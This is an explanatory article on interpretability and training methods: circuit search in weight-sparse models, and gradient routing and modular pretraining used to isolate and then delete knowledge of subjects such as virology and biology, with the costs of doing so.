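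Earlier studies had similarly found that a well-chosen mask can make an image-recognition network with random weights perform well. This is a stronger result than the lottery ticket hypothesis, which claims that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that would learn well if trained by themselves, because here the weights are never trained. Such masks can be found partly because there are so many to choose from. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ subsets of 30 nodes, and gradient descent can search them efficiently for one that happens to give the right answers. As with the multiple IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, a subgraph that can do a task is weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

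Gao and colleagues had conceded part of this, reporting that their circuits don't fully pass a stricter test in which each supposedly irrelevant node takes values from random text instead of its average. They argued that using averages was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unnatural activations should usually harm performance. The nonsense task weakens this argument, since a search can find the unusual cases where unnatural activations help.

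But the replication set the removed nodes to zero instead of their averages, because this usually gave smaller circuits. Its author acknowledges that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results therefore don't show that the string and bracket circuits are wrong, and the bracket circuit's successful prediction is a reason to trust it. The author also stresses that the problem is in the search for circuits and may not affect sparse training.

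Some evidence for sparse training doesn't depend on each task having its own circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The parts of a sparse model may therefore be clearer without corresponding to tasks.

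### Choosing where a model learns

Gradient routing skips the search for a boundary by deciding where it will be before training starts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, used it on language models in three steps:

1. Expand: add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch, but on text about the chosen subject, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers.
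3. Ablate: delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The routing step leaves the model's predictions unchanged and alters only what it learns from them. If a is a neuron's output and m is its mask, the neuron passes on

x = m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. So x always equals a, while the gradient through this neuron is multiplied by m. On text about the chosen subject, m is 1 for the designated neurons and 0 for the rest of the layer.

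In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 existing MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. After deleting these neurons, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text, then retrained it on two virology examples to see how much of the lost ability returned. The table shows how far the prediction error rose above its original level.

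| Text | After deletion | After repair and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The deletion harmed predictions on ordinary text more than on virology, so it wasn't selective on its own. The separation appeared only after the repair, when predictions on ordinary text had recovered almost completely. Predictions on virology recovered less, but most of their added error was gone too.

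The second row shows that the effect extended beyond the labelled words, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream, and that dimension also came to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". They suggest that the designated part learns features that are also useful for related text, and that when the model uses them there, the other parts have less error to learn from.

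Absorption gives gradient routing an advantage over filtering, which means removing the unwanted text before training. If some of that text goes undetected, an ordinary model learns from it, but under gradient routing much of what the model learns from it still ends up in the part that researchers will delete.

### From one subject to several modules

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) computed all the gradients normally, then discarded the updates to every weight outside the designated part, instead of blocking the gradient at a neuron's output. Blocking it there also disrupts learning in earlier layers and still lets some weights outside the designated part change. On some of the other text, they switched the designated part off so that the model learned to do without it.

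They used this to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology, then deleted them. Retraining took 350 steps to bring biology back to the level of an ordinary model, the same number as for a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A standard method that scrambles a finished model's representations of biology was undone in only 50 steps. Routing made training on general knowledge about 5–6% less efficient.

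To measure how much the remaining parts learn from unlabelled text, they trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled. The remaining parts learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, though even the largest is tiny by current standards.

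Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Each MLP block in their models has a large shared core and a small module for each subject, and its output is the sum of the parts that are switched on. Their 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so switching each one on or off gives 16 versions of the model from one training run. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and results were similar in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

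The researchers measure how much a model still knows about a removed subject by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to reach the same prediction error. On this scale, larger models lost more of a removed subject. But AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a summary of the study, notes that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. Anthropic calls the results preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* and hasn't used the method in any production model.

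More recent work applies routing to other problems. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a way to move hazardous knowledge within an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks. The method trains chosen blocks on the hazardous text so that researchers can remove them. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varies the share of training steps that use routing, which produces models that separate biology from other subjects to different degrees. As its title indicates, removal does more collateral damage when the subjects are more entangled.

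### Separation that researchers impose or discover

A virology module is a real part of the model Roland and colleagues trained, but its boundary exists because they labelled some text as virology. Its existence is therefore weak evidence about whether a model trained without labels would have divided its knowledge that way.

The data still affect how much a module can hold. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for one topic, and the model then predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model does 61% of the way through its training. A model trained without any stories on the topic did slightly better, matching an ordinary model at 65%. Models evidently learn most of what helps them predict those stories from other stories.

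The module also isn't a circuit for its subject in the usual sense, because it depends on the shared core for grammar, general knowledge and all attention. It may be necessary for virology, but it can't do anything alone. Most of the computation happens in the core, which is an ordinary dense network that still needs explaining.

Sparse training could provide evidence about structure in the data, because no labels tell the model which tasks to separate. If different tasks had largely distinct circuits, and still did when researchers retrained the model from a new random start, the tasks probably call for different computations. To show this, researchers would need faithful circuits, and they would need to compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated searches for one task, but the main result so far concerns circuit size. Roland and colleagues also cite work by Golechha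 and colleagues, who tried to train networks to form clusters that interact little. This training produced smaller circuits but didn't make the clusters more specialised by task.

Sparsity might even encourage sharing between tasks. If a model can keep only a few connections, learning the same operation separately for two tasks wastes some of them. A sparse model might therefore divide more readily into reusable operations than into separate circuits for each task.

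### What separation costs

Sharing lets a model apply what it learns from one kind of text to another. Roland and colleagues had about 40 million tokens for each specialist subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. A completely separate virology model would have to learn English from its 40 million tokens, which is 400 times less text than the general set. They also tested DEMix, an earlier design that has a module for each subject but no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had much less text than others, which they attribute to each module having to learn basic language separately.

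Their own method controls this trade-off through the probability that specialist text also updates the core. A higher probability makes the model better at the specialist subjects but leaves more of that knowledge behind when they remove the module. They set the probability to one half in the 800-million-parameter model. They also suspect that the retained subjects benefited from training alongside the others.

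These experiments measure prediction error on text similar to the training text, so they give only indirect evidence about how well models with separate circuits would handle unfamiliar problems. But they suggest that a model with a fully separate circuit for every task would learn more slowly and need more data, because it couldn't reuse operations across tasks.

A capability may also share so much with others that too little is left to separate, as with writing malware. Cloud and colleagues point out that general biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. A model could infer part of the rest from general biology, even if training on every document about weapons had updated only a module that its developers later deleted.
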